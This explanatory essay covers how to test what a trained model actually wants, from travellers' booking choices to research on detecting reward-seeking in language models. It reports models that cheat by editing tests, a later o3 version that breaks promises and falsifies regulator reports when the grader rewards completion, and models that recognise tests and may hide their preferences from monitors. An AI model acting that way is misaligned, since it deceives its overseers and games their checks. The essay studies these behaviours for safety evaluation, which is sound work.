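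The pairs have to be independent. Twenty-five matching choices form 300 pairs, but they contain much less information than 300 independent pairs. Even if Ana makes the same choice 25 times, her chance of choosing differently each time could still be about 11%, which would make about 20% of pairs violations.

The limit also applies only to pairs like those in the sample. If a tenth of later pairs are of a kind the company never sampled, the rule could fail for all of them, raising the overall violation rate to almost 11%. If all the choices resemble Ana's first three, 300 pairs without a violation support the rule about stops and the rule about departure time equally well. Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare exceptions. A violation that occurs once in 1,000 pairs has only a 26% chance of appearing among 300, so someone who suspects a particular exception should look for it directly.

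Human error can also make the test fail when the claim about what a traveller wants is true. Under the noisy-choice model, a traveller who cares only about stops but takes the better of the same two flights 88% of the time will choose differently in about 21% of pairs. Her choices refute the strict rule that she always chooses by stops, but they don't refute the claim that she cares only about stops. To test that claim, the company needs to know how many violations her mistakes alone would produce.

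### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Nobody writes down the rule a trained network follows, but researchers can look for cases where two possible goals would lead to different behaviour. This is hard when one of the goals is to do whatever earns reward, because that goal fits any training data. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated this goal from the intended one after training by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

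The simplest test would be to tell the model in its prompt that the grader wants one thing and its developers another. But a capable model might not believe this, or might recognize it as a test. The researchers therefore used documents to change the model's beliefs:

1. They chose a harmless matter of coding style with two options, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They described a world in which the grader prefers one option and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the other.
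3. A language model expanded this description into about 9,200 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, with half about each authority. The documents covered only what the authorities prefer. If they had shown AI systems following those preferences, the model could simply have imitated them.
4. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

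Let *R* be the share of programs that use single quotation marks. The researchers measured

*R*(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − *R*(grader wants double, leadership wants single)

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. Most comparisons use log-odds instead of raw rates, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

In early trials, documents about only one authority gave misleading results. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, so it adopted the style. Using documents in which two authorities disagree prevents this confusion, but the measure then only compares their influence. A positive gap shows that the grader has more influence than the leadership, though the leadership may still have some.

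Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose goals they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the authority the model had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training had moved it towards users. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it only after seeing the result.

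Two models trained by another group provide better evidence. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to make the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 cheat by editing the tests. On one matter of style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5.

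Across four stages of training and 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader on average, whether the alternative was users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between those other three authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model needed a tool to finish a programming task but could get it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed this.

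| What the model learned that the grader rewards | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version looks much worse once we compare the two rows. If the researchers had tested only models that believed the grader rewards honesty, it would have looked more honest than the early version. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

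Two results suggest that the late version was not just better at remembering the documents, though it did mention them more often in its reasoning. Both versions were about equally good at answering direct questions about the documents, and the gap in coding style still grew when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly. The second result is less convincing because it kept at most 1.1% of the early version's answers on each of ten task sets.

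All the evidence about change during training comes from a single run. Not finding the effect in another model would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. The course project that didn't find the effect in Olmo 3 may have tested a model that doesn't seek reward, or its documents may not have changed the model's behaviour enough to show it.

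### Reading beliefs inside a model

Different beliefs can lead to the same choice, so some researchers try to read a model's beliefs directly. They can check their readings only if they know what the model ought to believe. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a flight-booking task that allows this check. In each of five rounds, the language model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one a simulated traveller picked. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A traveller gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows 5⁴ − 1 = 624 travellers, excluding the one who gives every feature a weight of 0.

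With only 624 possible travellers, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. The researchers' program, the Bayesian Assistant, started by treating all of them as equally likely. After five rounds, it correctly predicted 81% of choices among new flights. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37%, hardly better than guessing, and did not improve after the first round.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model in two ways. Training on the travellers' true choices raised its accuracy to 61%, and training on the Assistant's guesses raised it to 76%, even though many of the guesses were wrong. The researchers had expected the guesses to be better at teaching the model to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs. After one round, the true answer often depends on preferences the traveller hasn't yet revealed, whereas the Assistant's guess depends only on the choices so far.

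Asking the model for its beliefs also worked fairly well. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, simulated travellers asked the models to rate the travellers' preferences, for example for price, from 1 to 5. Recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally more accurate than the ones the models gave directly, so the models must have had some information about the travellers that they weren't using.

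Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, looked inside the same models. They set four requirements for a model that makes decisions by Bayes' rule, and concentrated on the versions of Gemma:

- **It acts as Bayes' rule recommends.** The version trained on the Assistant's guesses made the same recommendation as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. It also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's last choice an average probability of 17%, against 26% for the other version.
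- **It represents the right beliefs.** The researchers trained probes, simple formulas that try to calculate the Assistant's beliefs from the model's internal activity. The probes worked on both fine-tuned versions, better on the first, and found almost nothing in the original model.
- **It uses those beliefs.** The researchers averaged the internal activity from 500 examples in which the Assistant was most confident of a particular preference, such as a low price. They blended this average into the model's activity in other conversations and checked whether its recommendation changed when the Assistant's would have. Random activity of the same strength had hardly any effect.
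- **It turns beliefs into choices correctly.** The researchers took the beliefs that the probes had found and calculated the best flight from them by formula. If this does much better than the model itself, the model is wasting information.

| Requirement | Measure | Trained on the Assistant's guesses | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Agreement with the Assistant (chance is 0.33) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
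| Represents | Distance between the probed beliefs and the Assistant's before the last round (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Uses | Correct response to an inserted belief (chance is 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Turns into choices | Extra agreement from using the formula (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the first version meets the first two requirements and partly meets the others, while the second version meets only the first two. Probes could detect beliefs about travellers in the second version, but inserting new beliefs hardly affected its recommendations. Even in the first version, probes could detect a belief in the upper layers of the network, where changing it no longer had any effect. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

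The researchers also swapped beliefs between the two versions. Inserting the first version's beliefs into the second raised its score on the third test from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse swap lowered the first version's score from 0.77 to 0.61. The two versions therefore differ both in the quality of their beliefs and in how they use them.

The four requirements compare the model with an Assistant that starts by giving every traveller equal probability. They don't test whether the prior is right, so a model could meet all four and still start from poor assumptions about real people.

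Qiu and colleagues also collected choices from 500 real people, who first stated their preferences. Every model, including the Assistant, did worse with them than with simulated travellers, because people's choices didn't always match what they had said. The original language models, which couldn't learn from a traveller's choices, did surprisingly well. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to assumptions the models already had, for example that people like cheap flights. With real people, nobody has a list of correct beliefs to train a probe against. A designer could train one on simulated travellers and apply it to Ana, but would have to assume that the model represents her the same way it represents them.

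Newer tools don't need a list of correct beliefs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used one language model to describe a sample of another model's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. If the first model wrote "this traveller is in a hurry" for activity that meant "this traveller dislikes stops", and the third model still reconstructed that activity accurately, the system would earn full reward even though the description would mislead readers. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training, and the researchers confirmed their main examples by other methods.

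Anthropic, where this work was done, is cautious about relying on such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that the company already bases some of its monitors on it. But the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) makes the same point about monitoring in general, noting that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

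### Every check needs a licence

The tests described so far share a difficulty with the learners they are meant to check. A learner generalizes from a few of Ana's choices to all of them, and a tester generalizes from a few of the learner's responses to all of those. The argument that testing can't escape the original problem goes as follows:

1. A check observes what a learner does, or what happens inside it, in a limited set of cases.
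2. The tester wants a conclusion about cases outside that set.
3. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that what the learner does in the tests determines what it does elsewhere.
4. The test results can't establish this premise, because a learner for which it is false could have produced the same results.
5. The premise therefore needs support from somewhere else, and any check that supplies this support needs a premise of its own.

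The premise in step 3 is a determination rule about learners. Let *T*(*x*) be everything that learner *x* does in the tests and *U*(*x*) what it does in the other cases that matter. For any two learners *x* and *y* of the relevant kind, the premise says

*T*(*x*) = *T*(*y*) → *U*(*x*) = *U*(*y*)

Højmark and colleagues state several such premises for their own method. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may seek reward when it writes code but not when it chats. They test copies of the model fine-tuned on documents but draw conclusions about the original, so they must assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. They did not broadly compare the copies with the original on unrelated tasks. They also assume that the model's concept of a grader matches the one in the documents.

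One reply is that the premise of a check can be weaker than the assumption it checks, and easier to support. The regress of checks, like the regress of priors about priors, has to end somewhere, but it may be able to end at a modest premise. The premise could hold both for a program that avoids stops and for one that seeks mornings, so a tester can accept it before knowing which one is being tested. Testers also have an advantage over learners, because they can copy a program, reset it and give it thousands of invented bookings, while a learner can't do any of this with Ana.

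Random sampling supports the reply best. If a company draws its test cases at random from all the bookings it handled this month, the sampling procedure justifies a conclusion about the rest of the month's bookings. The company doesn't have to assume anything about travellers, but it does have to assume that it can recognize a bad booking when it audits one. This justification covers only this month's bookings. To extend the conclusion to next month, the company must also assume that nothing important will change, and a strike or a new route could make that false.

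For questions such as whether a model seeks reward, the support has to come from other models whose goals the testers know, just as facts about Italians and Danes support "nationality determines language". Little such support exists so far. Højmark and colleagues validated their method on five models, with one partial failure. Even if the five had been a random sample of the models that matter and the method had been right about all of them, a failure rate of up to 45% would still be consistent with the results at 95% confidence. The researchers add that their own three models may have learned only surface patterns, which could be easier to detect than a goal that developed over a long training run. The reply is therefore correct about what testers could do, but they haven't yet gathered enough support to rely on a clean result from a new model.

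### When the model recognizes the test

Even a well-chosen sample of test cases can mislead if the model recognizes tests. Whether the model takes a case to be a test is another feature of that case. If the model recognizes every test, this feature is present in all the test data and usually absent afterwards. The tester then can't tell whether the good behaviour they observe depends on it, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

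When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models responded this way. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another identified the stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Both gave the answer a well-behaved model would give. In the later experiments, which used documents, the researchers looked for signs that models doubted what they had learned and found no clear cases. But they warn that more capable models might notice that someone has changed their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

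Tests can still be useful when a model detects some of them. Suppose a booking program always behaves well when it detects a test, and it passes 300 tests, 30 of which it didn't detect. Only those 30 are evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, so the 95% upper limit on its rate of bad bookings in that case is about 10%, rather than the roughly 1% it would be if all 300 had gone undetected. If the testers don't know how many tests went undetected, they can't calculate a limit.

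Reading internal activity can help estimate that number. Using their tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such tools are therefore useful for checking behavioural tests, even if nobody would rely on them alone. Combining the two methods also relies on an assumption, that they don't fail in the same cases. If each missed 10% of problems independently, together they would miss only 1%, but if both missed the same problems, the second method would add nothing.

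A booking company could also audit real bookings, choosing them at random after the program has made them and asking the travellers whether the flight suited them. Because the program can't distinguish these bookings from any others when it makes them, the audit would catch a program that behaves well only in tests. However, some travellers would already have paid for the wrong flight.
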